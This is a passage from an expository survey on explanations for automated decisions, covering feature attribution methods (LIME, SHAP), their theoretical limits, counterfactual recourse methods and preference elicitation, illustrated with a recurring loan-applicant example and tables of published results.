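These probabilities depend on what values the other features might have taken instead. To measure how far the applicant's income explains her rejection, one can keep it at 35, draw her other features from some group of people and count the rejections. Researchers call the source of those values the reference distribution.

Suppose there are two possible reference groups, one younger and one older. In both, half of the people have an income of at least 40, half have a debt of at most 10, and income, debt and length of credit history are independent of one another. In the younger group, 10% of people have 10 years of credit history, compared with 80% in the older group.

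| Held at the applicant's present value | Rejected, younger group | Rejected, older group |
|---|---|---|
| History | 75% | 75% |
| Income | 90% | 20% |
| Debt | 90% | 20% |
| History and income | 100% | 100% |

When the applicant is compared with the younger group, her low income seems to explain the rejection better than her short history does. When she is compared with the older group, her income explains very little, even though she and the lender's rule are the same in both cases. The full sufficient reason scores 100% in both columns, and changing income alone fails to reverse the rejection whichever group is used. So the choice of group mainly affects the scores of features that are only part of an explanation. Someone planning her next application should arguably use the range of situations she could be in by then instead of either group.

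Biradar and colleagues' responsibility index scores features without using reference groups. A feature's score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest set of features that includes it and would reverse the decision if changed. History scores 1, and income and debt score ½ each. But the index doesn't account for how hard each change is, and history takes six years to change.

For images, the reference is often a blank colour that covers part of the picture. Kelly and Chockler found a small patch of a photograph that was enough for a neural network to answer "ladybug" when they blanked out everything else. When they restored a few more pixels from the photograph, the answer changed to "eft", a young newt. The patch was therefore enough against a blank background, but not against every background.

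Watson and colleagues report a similar result for text. Their classifier correctly labelled the phrase "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. In one test, they put words from the phrase back into a string of placeholders, and "choose" alone was enough for a negative label. In another, they replaced words in the full phrase with placeholders, and replacing "paul" alone flipped the label. If "choose" guaranteed a negative label, replacing "paul" could not have changed it. The exact correspondence between sufficient reasons and reversing sets therefore does not hold for these looser versions.

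*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) looks for features that do well on both criteria. A set of features is sufficient if the model's average output stays close to the original when one keeps the set and redraws everything else. It is necessary if redrawing the set, and keeping everything else, brings the output close to the model's average over the reference distribution. The method searches for a small set that minimises:

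α × (gap from the original output) + (1 − α) × (gap from the average output)

Only sufficiency counts when α is 1, and only necessity counts when α is 0. If the total is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). For example, if α is 0.5 and the total is 0.05, neither gap exceeds 0.1.

α affects which features the explanation contains. In one experiment, a model used 10 features to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. When explanations were limited to three features, the features selected changed steadily as α rose. In brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient regions covered one or two of them but never all, while the necessary regions covered at least part of every one. Someone who saw only the sufficient region might not realise that the network could also have based its answer on another haemorrhage.

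Part of an image can be "necessary" in the paper's sense even if masking it would not reverse the decision. Masking all the haemorrhages in one scan brought the network's output to about 0.64, its output for an average image. With a cut-off of one half, the network would still have reported a haemorrhage. The paper also acknowledges that its explanations depend on the choice of reference distribution, and leaves a principled way of choosing one to future work.

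### Testing the reasons that language models give

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether the factors language models cite for their decisions are necessary or sufficient for those decisions. They used two tasks, each with 100 invented cases. In one, the model matched a client, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined a harmless request with three or four risky passages, such as a jailbreak attempt or a request for illegal advice. Along with each decision, the model picked the three most influential features from a fixed list and ranked them.

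To measure necessity, the researchers changed one feature, ran the model three times and counted how often its decision changed. For clients, they replaced the feature's value with the most different one available, and for prompts they deleted one risky passage. To measure sufficiency, they kept one feature and either marked the client's other 17 features as unknown or deleted the prompt's other risky passages. They counted how often the model returned its original decision.

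| Average result | Choosing an adviser | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between the model's order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The averages cover eight models by the paper's count, four of which are GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Results varied widely. On prompts, the correlation with necessity was 0.014 for Haiku and 0.711 for Gemini, and Gemini's correlation with sufficiency was 0.755.

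The models' reasons were better than random but unreliable. The bottom two rows make the adviser task look worse than it was, because each client has 15 unnamed features that could score higher than the weakest named one, while a prompt has at most one. It is fairer to compare the three named features with the three highest-scoring unnamed ones. Their average necessity scores were 0.584 and 0.561, respectively, and their average sufficiency scores were almost identical. The models therefore missed some influential features, but the features they named were about as influential as the top three they left out.

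More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which features to name. In the adviser task, the share of responses that left out a feature with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The correlation between its ordering of the features and their necessity improved less steadily, rising from 0.194 to 0.452 at medium effort, then falling to 0.353 at high effort.

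The instructions asked the models to consider both whether changing a feature would alter the outcome (necessity) and whether the feature alone would determine it (sufficiency). No single ranking could have done well on both. In the adviser task, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the named features had an average correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

The necessity scores also depended on how large a change the researchers made. In a separate check on two of the Claude models, they replaced the passage that the model had named first. The rating changed about 71% of the time when the replacement came from a different risk category, and 31% of the time when it came from the same category. Any change in the rating counted, even from 4 to 5.

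The researchers' necessity test can also miss joint causes, because they changed only one feature at a time. If our lender were a language model and cited the applicant's income, income would get a necessity score of zero, since changing it alone makes no difference. But income did contribute to her rejection, and one of her two fixes combines raising it with changing her debt. The researchers would have had to change income and debt together to detect income's contribution.

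## Can a feature attribution tell a person what to change?

A feature attribution can show a person which features counted against her, but it is an unreliable guide to what she should change. It gives no target values and often doesn't show whether she should raise or lower a feature. The scores also depend on what the method compares her with, so a single rejection can produce several rankings of the features.

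### LIME fits a straight line near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain a classifier by replacing it, in the neighbourhood of one case, with a much simpler model. Their program, LIME, makes thousands of altered copies of the case and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for the linear model g that makes this total as small as possible:

sum over copies z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

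Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The linear model may use only a few features, and its coefficients are the explanation. Copies of a text have some words removed, and copies of a photograph have some patches greyed out.

When the features are numbers, the coefficients are slopes, so they have a direction, but they describe only the neighbourhood set by π. For the applicant with an income of 35, a debt of 15 and 4 years of credit history, π might be so narrow that only copies with an income under 40 and less than 10 years of history count. The lender's classifier rejects all of these copies, so the best-fitting line is flat and all three features get a coefficient of zero. A wider neighbourhood would include some approvals, but a straight line still cannot represent that a higher income helps only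 if her debt also falls. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist when a classifier is highly non-linear near the case.

### SHAP divides the decision among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value, which is a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the features are the players and the classifier's output is the winnings.

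The calculation starts from a reference profile and switches the features, one at a time, to the applicant's values. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when its turn comes. Because the credit depends on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

score of feature i = average over orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of features switched before i, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values.

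Suppose the reference is an approved applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 10 years of history. A rejection counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The three features can be switched from the reference's values to the rejected applicant's in six orders, and in each order one switch turns the approval into a rejection.

| Order of switching | Switch that causes the rejection |
|---|---|
| History, income, debt | Income |
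| History, debt, income | Debt |
| Income, history, debt | History |
| Debt, history, income | History |
| Income, debt, history | History |
| Debt, income, history | History |

History therefore scores 4/6, and income and debt score 1/6 each. History ranks highest, but it is the only one of the three features that the applicant cannot speed up.

The answer depends on the reference. In practice, SHAP usually compares a person with a whole group and averages the results, so the last two rows use the reference groups from earlier. In those groups, 10% of the younger people and 80% of the older people have 10 years of history.

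| Compared with | History | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10, history 10 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Income 40, debt 10, history 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Income 35, debt 15, history 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The younger group | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The older group | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When the reference applicant also has 4 years of history, history gets a score of zero, although waiting six years would be enough to reverse the rejection. The scores for the younger group are all small because the lender rejects 67.5% of that group, which leaves only 0.325 to divide among the features.

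Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores plus the average output for the reference must equal the output for the person. A missing feature must score zero. And if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three, but Lundberg and Lee found a π that makes its regression return Shapley values. The proof assumes that some way of filling in missing features has already been chosen, so it does not show which row of the table is right.

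When features are correlated, an attribution also depends on how missing features are filled in. SHAP's definition draws them from people who resemble the applicant on the known features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that this can give credit to a feature the classifier never uses. In Beckers's loan example, everyone who rents a safe deposit box gets a loan, so the box could receive credit for an approval. The common alternative draws the missing features without regard to the known ones, but this tests the classifier on profiles that may never occur.

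### A high score is not advice

Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature example in which the score is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0 and someone with x = 1 scores 2, so the Shapley value of x for her is 2. Any change to x would lower her score, but she might conclude from the Shapley value that a higher x would raise it.

Even for a linear model, SHAP values can mislead someone who reads them as advice. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points for every thousand of income, and the average income is 50 thousand. Income then has a SHAP value of −30 for an applicant earning 35 thousand, 0 for one earning 50 thousand and +20 for one earning 60 thousand, although an extra thousand would add 2 points for each of them.

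Kumar and colleagues explain that choosing an approved applicant as the reference does not solve the problem, because a Shapley value averages over many comparisons and only one of them matches what the person could do. In the first row of the table, income scores 1/6 because switching it causes the rejection when history has already been switched and debt has not. That comparison describes someone with a short history and a debt of 10. Our applicant has a debt of 15, and changing her income alone would not change the decision.

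Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, try to make SHAP more useful by choosing the reference separately for each person. Their version compares a rejected person with the 100 most similar people whom the classifier approves. It also gives each feature a direction, up if those people's average value is higher than hers and down if it is lower. If the approved people most like our applicant have an income of 40, a debt of 10 and 4 years of history, the method tells her to raise her income and cut her debt, which is one of her two fixes, and gives both features equal scores.

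However, averaging can hide the fact that there are separate fixes. Suppose half of her approved neighbours have that profile and the other half have an income of 35, a debt of 15 and 10 years of history. History then scores 1/2, and income and debt score 1/4 each. All three directions are right, but the scores don't show that changing history alone is enough or that income and debt must change together. If she moved to the average of her neighbours, with an income of 37.5, a debt of 12.5 and 7 years of history, the lender would still reject her.

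Albini and colleagues tested their method on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, using up to 4,000 unfavourable predictions from each. They simulated a user who changes only the top few features, in the suggested directions, until the decision flips. They measured the size of the change by how far the features moved through the population's ranking. On all three datasets, their method required a smaller change than SHAP with standard references more often than it required a larger one.

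The comparison does not show how much of this came from the better reference. The version with that reference used directions worked out for each person, while the standard versions used the same direction for everybody on each feature, based on the feature's correlation with the outcome in the training data. Ordinary SHAP might also have done better with personal directions.

### How often do the top features reverse a decision?

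In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used counterfactual searches to check the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest. They took 200 cases from each of three income and credit datasets. To test whether a feature was necessary for a decision, they let the search change only that feature and measured how often it found a change that reversed the decision. To test whether the feature was sufficient, they held it fixed and let everything else vary. They ran the searches with DiCE and with the method of Wachter and colleagues, asking for between one and eight different counterfactuals per case.

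In the German credit data, which has 20 features, none of the top three features reached 50% on necessity, and many were below 30%. Changing the other 17 features reversed the decision almost every time. Holding a top feature fixed hardly ever prevented a reversal in the German credit or census income data. In the third dataset, from LendingClub, changing LIME's top-ranked feature was nearly always enough to find a single counterfactual, and in 98% of cases that feature was the loan grade. The lender assigns that grade, so a borrower cannot simply change it.

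These results are less damaging to LIME and SHAP than they look. There are many more ways to reverse a decision by changing seventeen features than by changing one. A yes/no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce at most one of eight different counterfactuals. The sufficiency test is even harsher. No single feature is sufficient for our applicant's rejection, so even a perfect ranking would fail the test. Mothilal and colleagues also found that higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, which is some evidence that the rankings are informative.

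The clearest exception was a hospital model that used 222 features to predict whether emergency patients would be admitted. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature reversed the prediction almost twice as often as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the triage nurse's severity rating. LIME's and SHAP's importance scores for this model were almost uncorrelated.

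Cheon and colleagues measure usefulness for recourse more directly. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that lead to the desired decision:

responsiveness = permitted values that give approval / all permitted values

In one example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Her age scores 0, because she cannot change it.

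For our applicant, suppose the permitted values of history are the whole numbers from 5 to 20. Eleven of these sixteen values are at least 10, so history scores 11/16, or about 0.69. Income and debt score 0 because changing either one alone would not change the decision. The scores also depend on the range chosen. If history could go up to 50 years, it would score 41/46, or about 0.89. A bigger drawback for her is that a list based on these scores would include only history. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning people about joint changes when every feature scores 0, but she would not get that warning because her history score is above 0.

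They tested LIME and SHAP on three credit datasets. For each applicant a model rejected, they listed the four features with the highest scores, as a lender might in a refusal notice, and checked whether changing any one of the four could reverse the decision. These are the results for logistic regression, a linear classifier, as shares of all rejected applicants.

| Dataset | Some one-feature fix exists | LIME names one | SHAP names one | SHAP names one, immutable features removed |
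|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Credit | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

In the home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP's lists contained no feature that could reverse the decision. But 59% of the rejected applicants could not have reversed it by changing any single feature, so no list of this kind could have helped them. Of all rejected applicants, 36.8% needed to change several features together, and 22.2% had no recourse at all. Among those who could reverse the decision by changing one feature, SHAP listed such a feature for 55%. Removing features that nobody can change, such as age, raised this share to 72%. It also raised the share from 73% to 92% in the Give Me Credit data and from 0% to 47% in the German credit data. A lender that uses SHAP for these lists should at least remove the features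 that nobody can change.

Lists based on responsiveness scores never included a useless feature, but that was guaranteed, because the researchers chose features by the same criterion they used to judge them.

Knowing which feature to change may still not be enough. In a further test, Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, on a version of the Give Me Credit data with finer-grained values. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 could get approval only by reducing that income by at least 581. Another was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, but not at 55%, and then again at anything below about 50%. A list that said only "credit utilisation" could easily have led her to pay off too much or too little. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists named even one feature that could get the applicant approved when changed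 alone, would still do so at any value past some threshold, and had to move in the direction most people would expect.

### When approval lies in both directions

Credit utilisation also illustrates a theorem by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They prove that for some classifiers, no attribution can meet both of two requirements. The first is that whenever a person has a reachable change that would give her what she wants, the attribution points towards one. The second is that the attribution is continuous, meaning that people with nearly identical features get nearly identical attributions.

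The model would approve people who match the applicant above in everything except credit utilisation if their utilisation was below about 0.50 or between about 0.65 and 0.68, but reject them between those ranges. If they can change only their utilisation, and by at most 0.1, someone at 0.53 can get approved only by lowering it, so her attribution must be negative to point the right way. Someone at 0.63 can get approved only by raising it, so hers must be positive. If the attribution varies continuously from one to the other, it must be zero for somebody in between. She could get approved by moving either way, but her attribution doesn't indicate either change.

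A counterfactual explanation avoids the zero by changing abruptly at the midpoint. Everyone below the midpoint gets advice to reduce their utilisation and everyone above it gets advice to increase it, so two almost identical people on either side get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues count this as a failure of continuity, and their theorem also covers counterfactual explanations.

The theorem needs only mild assumptions. A person's gain from a change must depend only on the classifier's output before and after it. There must be some output that would satisfy her when her present one does not. The space of features must also contain a line along which people can move, and that line must be longer than the distance any one person can cover. Then there is some continuous classifier for which the two requirements conflict. Fokkema and colleagues find the conflict even in a simple quadratic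 and expect it in most models complicated enough to be of practical interest, though the proof does not show that every classifier has it.

Another demonstration uses a program that rejects profile pictures when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and three gradient-based methods all produced a flat map of the pixels. Following any of these maps would not have got the picture accepted, but darkening the background would have.

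The conflict disappears if people face no constraints on what they can change and the approved profiles form a convex region. In a convex region, every profile on a straight line between two approved ones is also approved, so the direction to the nearest approved profile is unique and changes smoothly with the applicant's profile. The region would be convex if a lender approved only applicants with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10. Our lender's region is not convex, because it also approves anyone with a long history, and a profile between the two kinds of approved applicant may fail both tests.

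Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of directions instead of one. They say that if a single direction is required, recourse should take priority over continuity. That seems right, because an applicant at 0.577 has little reason to mind that someone at 0.578 gets different advice, as long as her own advice works.

### When the scores reveal nothing about nearby changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic result for a narrower group of methods, those that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the person and its average output for the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated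 Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a straight line from a reference to the input.

An attribution score may not show whether raising a feature would help, even when the network uses only that feature. Suppose a network scores applicants on income alone and gives 0.3 to an income of 35. If the average output for the reference group is 0.5, a complete attribution method must give income a score of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. Changing the network only for incomes above 80 can lower that average to 0.1. Income's score at 35 then becomes +0.2, even though the network's outputs for incomes near 35 are unchanged. Similar changes can produce two networks that give income the same score at 35, although a small raise would help the applicant under one and hurt under the other.

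Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is possible for any score and any behaviour near the person, so no rule for reading the scores can be reliable for every network. If a rule yields the advice "raise this feature" with a probability of at least 80% for every network where that would help, it can guarantee at most a 20% chance of yielding "don't" where it would not. Choosing "raise" at random 80% of the time does equally well.

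The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, that the reference includes some cases outside the range of changes she is considering, and that the family of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not. In a linear model, someone who knows the feature's reference average can recover its weight by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between the person's value and that average, unless the difference is zero.

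This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They took 20 test cases from each dataset and used each method to predict whether increasing a feature slightly would raise the output more than decreasing it. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and simple slopes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on images.

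In the experiments, a higher score counted as evidence that increasing the feature would help. The income example showed that this rule fails even for a linear model whenever a person is below average on a feature that helps. That may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was the lowest value of every feature rather than the average. The poor results are therefore partly due to how the scores were read. They still matter, because people do read scores that way, and the theorem shows that no better reading would work for every network.

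The slope of the output at the person's current position reliably shows the effect of sufficiently small changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a fairly smooth model reacts to a 5% change in any of ten features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. A counterfactual search also tries altered inputs.

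### What attributions are good for

Attributions are more useful to someone trying to find out what is wrong with a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on newsgroup posts to tell Christian from atheist writing. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages.

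Most crowd workers who saw explanations from both classifiers correctly chose the one that would do better in the real world. They did better with LIME than with a method that removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning used LIME to pick words for the classifier to ignore. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the retrained classifiers were considerably more accurate on the web pages.

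The best-known test used a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues had built in this flaw deliberately by training it on 20 photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Highlighting the snow still helps a developer find the flaw, but the test did not involve anyone who needed to change something about themselves to get a different decision.

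Kumar and colleagues are more sceptical of attributions, even for this purpose. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output and trusted it too much. They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate against real people but appear fair because they do not discriminate on the artificial profiles SHAP uses.

An attribution also doesn't require knowing how hard each change would be or what a person can do, so a lender who lacks this information can still tell our applicant that her debt counted against her. But someone must choose a reference or a neighbourhood instead, and that choice is harder for her to notice or dispute than a claim that she could easily earn more.

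The law mostly requires reasons too. According to Cheon and colleagues, American lenders typically use methods such as SHAP and LIME to choose the principal reasons in their refusal notices. The researchers accept that such lists may identify the main factors correctly, but object that a lender can give true reasons that leave the applicant no way to act. In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to an explanation for decisions in high-risk areas. SHAP scores might contribute to the explanation that the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025), but they would not show how much the result would have changed with different data. None of these rules requires a lender to name a change that would get the applicant approved.

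## Which fix should be named when several would work?

Many fixes would usually work, and the best one depends on things only the applicant knows. Researchers have proposed offering her several fixes, learning what she finds hard, or letting her set limits and explore. All three can improve on a single fix chosen for everyone, but most of the evidence comes from simulated people.

### Why the choice gives the lender power

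Our applicant has only two minimal fixes because the lender's rule allows only two ways to be approved. Most classifiers allow far more. The earlier lender adds salary to five times savings, so any mix of higher pay and extra savings that raises the total enough would work. Having many possible fixes also makes advice harder to test, because someone who makes a different change that would also work will not match the suggestion.

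Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing which fix to name gives the lender a new kind of power. A lender that doesn't disclose its whole model has to select what to tell the applicant. Neither the law nor the technical proposals specify which features it may mention or how hard it should assume each change to be, so it can decide both in its own interest. For example, if an applicant wants a loan only at a low interest rate, the lender could instead tell her how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most, and she might not realise that a cheaper loan was possible.

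Similarly, if our lender also sold debt-consolidation loans, it would have a reason to tell the applicant to raise her income and cut her debt without telling her that she could wait instead. Checking whether the advice was valid would not reveal the problem, because both fixes are valid.

A well-meaning lender would also struggle to choose. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job, the lender should tell him about the income option. To know which case applies, the lender would need to ask about his health, family and plans, so trying to respect his autonomy would mean invading his privacy.

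They suggest requiring lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's best interests, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. Disclosure alone would probably not help our applicant much, because she could learn that the lender divides each change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) and still not know that she could also wait.

### Offering a varied set

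DiCE, the method from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, rewards its suggestions for differing from one another. It looks for the set that makes this total as small as possible:

average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the applicant − λ₂ × det(K)

The first two terms do much the same job as those in the search by Wachter and colleagues. K is a square table that compares every suggestion with every other. The entry for suggestions i and j is:

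K(i, j) = 1 / (1 + distance between i and j)

Each entry in the table K compares two suggestions. It is 1 if they are identical and shrinks as they become more different. The determinant, det(K), reduces the table to a single score. For two suggestions, the score is 1 − k², where k is the entry comparing them, so identical suggestions score 0 and very different ones score nearly 1.

We use the earlier MADs of 10 for income, 5 for debt and 3 for history, and average the distance over the three features. Our applicant's two fixes are then 1.17 apart, so k is 0.46 and the determinant is 0.79. If both fixes cut her debt to 10, but one set her income at 40 and the other at 41, the determinant would be only 0.06.

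With the weights used in the paper (λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1), her two minimal fixes are the best possible pair. But if λ₂ were 2, changing the second suggestion from waiting six years to waiting nine would lower the total. The extra three years would make the two suggestions more different without helping her.

In tests on four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions changed the decision and differed from one another, even when the researchers asked for ten per person. An ordinary search run from ten random starting points worked less well, and on the COMPAS data most of its results were duplicates or failed to change the decision. But DiCE's suggestions were usually further from the person's present situation than those of methods that ignored variety.

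Varied suggestions can still be useless. For a 22-year-old woman whom a model predicted to earn at most $50,000, one of DiCE's four suggestions was to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The determinant increases with any difference between suggestions, whether or not the person could act on it, though a user can rule out such changes in advance.

Researchers still commonly compare other methods with DiCE, as in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026). The DiCE paper did not test whether people find a varied set of suggestions helpful. In *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues object that a large set may contain no easy option for a particular person, and that people can properly compare only a few options at a time. Barocas and colleagues add that each additional suggestion reveals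 more about the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

For a rule as simple as our lender's, it would be better to offer the smallest change for each reversing set. The applicant would see both routes to approval and nothing unnecessary. With twenty features, there could be too many reversing sets for this to work.

### Learning what the person finds hard

A lender that can name only one fix could first ask our applicant, "Would you rather earn 5 more and owe 5 less, or wait six years?" It could then offer the one she picks, and she wouldn't have to put a number on how hard either would be.

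Asking about one feature at a time might not show which fix is easiest. Suppose an applicant says that raising her income is easier than cutting her debt, and that both are easier than waiting. Her ranking would be the same whether the efforts were 1, 2 and 6 or 3, 4 and 6. In the first case, making both changes takes 3 and is easier than waiting. In the second, it takes 7 and waiting is easier.

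Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, prove that a ranking of features is not always enough to identify the best fix. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each feature f an ease score β and assumes:

P(f is easier to change than g) = e^β(f) / (e^β(f) + e^β(g))

The paper's example compares one fix that changes the loan amount and the applicant's age with another that changes her address and income. The first fix's chance of being easier is the average probability that one of its features is easier to change than one of the second's, taken over all four pairings. If e^β, which is higher for features that are easier to change, is 10 for loan amount, 3 for address, 2 for income and 1 for age, the first fix has a 55% chance of being easier. If the values are 10, 9, 8 and 1, its chance falls to 32%, although the order of the features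 has not changed.

They therefore propose asking people to compare whole fixes and working out the ease scores from the answers. In simulations with 20 features, this method recovered the scores used to generate the simulated answers, but they did not survey real people. Their model also gives each feature a single score, however large the change, so a $100 raise gets the same score as a $10,000 raise.

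Who answers the questions also matters. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) used the same model with comparisons from experts. De Toni and colleagues object that estimating effort for a whole population can lead to poor advice for an individual. Their program, PEAR, questions the person during the search. In each round it shows her usually two to four plans, and she picks the one she prefers. PEAR then updates its estimate of how much effort each change would take her, and chooses the next plans to learn as much as possible from her answer. The estimate for a step can depend on earlier steps, since a pay rise, for example, may be easier to get after a degree. In simulations, after only a handful of questions, its plans took up to 50% less effort than those from methods that ignored personal preferences.

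*HARE* (Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues, 2025) makes fewer assumptions about how hard changes are for a person. Its program starts from a fix produced by any existing method, creates varied alternatives around it, and moves each one towards the person's current situation until it is only just enough for approval. The person then compares the alternatives in pairs, and the winner becomes the starting point for another round.

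HARE was tested on simulated people. For each person, the computer picked a random point on the decision boundary as the ideal fix, then answered every question by choosing the option closer to that point. On census data, the method of Wachter and colleagues produced fixes at an average distance of 0.93 from the ideal. Asking thirty questions in one round reduced this to 0.69, and splitting them into five rounds reduced it to 0.58. Choosing among the alternatives at random gave 1.01, so the improvement came from the answers.

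Thirty questions may be too many. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites 3 to 10 rounds as the usual ideal. HARE did about as well with 10 questions as with 30 in the one-round test on the census data, though the extra questions helped more on the other datasets.

The simulated people are a bigger weakness. One of them worked 35 hours a week, had no investment gains, and ideally wanted to work 2 hours a week with gains of about $17,000. HARE suggested 20.5 hours and gains of about $12,500. Kancheti and colleagues call this more reasonable for that user, but few real people can decide to make $12,500 from investments.

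Real people may also change their minds when they see the options. Someone might say she would rather raise her income than her credit score, until she learns that she would need an income of 150 instead of 100. She might then prefer an income of 110 with a slightly better credit score. This is a good reason to ask about whole fixes, but whoever selects the options can then influence her answer. Kancheti and colleagues warn about this and recommend letting people reject every option. Our applicant would need that choice too, because she may prefer the six-year wait to the other options and still be unable to wait that long for the money.

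Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, tested a guided approach with twelve people, each playing a fictional loan applicant. Their program, based on PEAR, proposed one plan at a time. The user rated the plan, said how achievable each change was, and either accepted it or asked for another. Participants also used a program that let them explore freely. Their ratings of the two did not differ significantly, but a study this small could easily have missed a real difference. Some participants found exploring more exciting because it gave them more plans and more control, but one said that it "took too much time and confused me".

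### Letting the person set limits and explore

*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) gives the person more control. It shows her five plans and lets her specify how hard each feature is to change, what range of values she would accept, and how many features a plan may alter, then produces five new plans. She can also try any values and see how the model's score changes.

GAM Coach works with a generalised additive model, which looks up a score for each feature value and for some pairs of values, then adds the scores. A solver then finds the plan with the lowest penalty, much as in the method of Ustun and colleagues. If the user says a feature is easy to change, the program lowers the penalty for changing it. If she says it is impossible to change, the program removes it from the search. She can also save a digitally signed receipt for a plan, which puts into practice Wachter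 and colleagues' idea that a lender could promise to honour its advice.

Wang and colleagues recruited 50 people online and analysed the results of the 41 who got at least half of a short quiz right. Participants imagined that a lender had rejected them, then used the program until they found a plan they liked.

| What the 41 participants did | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose plans that reflected their own settings | 33 people |
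| Chose default plans | 8 people |
| Batches of five plans seen | 3 (median) |
| Time to find a satisfactory plan | 8 min 38 s (average) |
| Features changed in a chosen plan | 2.11 (average) |
| Tried out values of their own | 32 people |

Participants disagreed about which changes were easy. Six of the plans they chose had the loan amount set as "very easy" to change, and nine had it set as "impossible", so no single set of difficulty ratings could suit both groups. Seven people also reported strange suggestions, such as asking for $13 more in order to get the loan, which suggests that exploring the options can help expose faults in a model.

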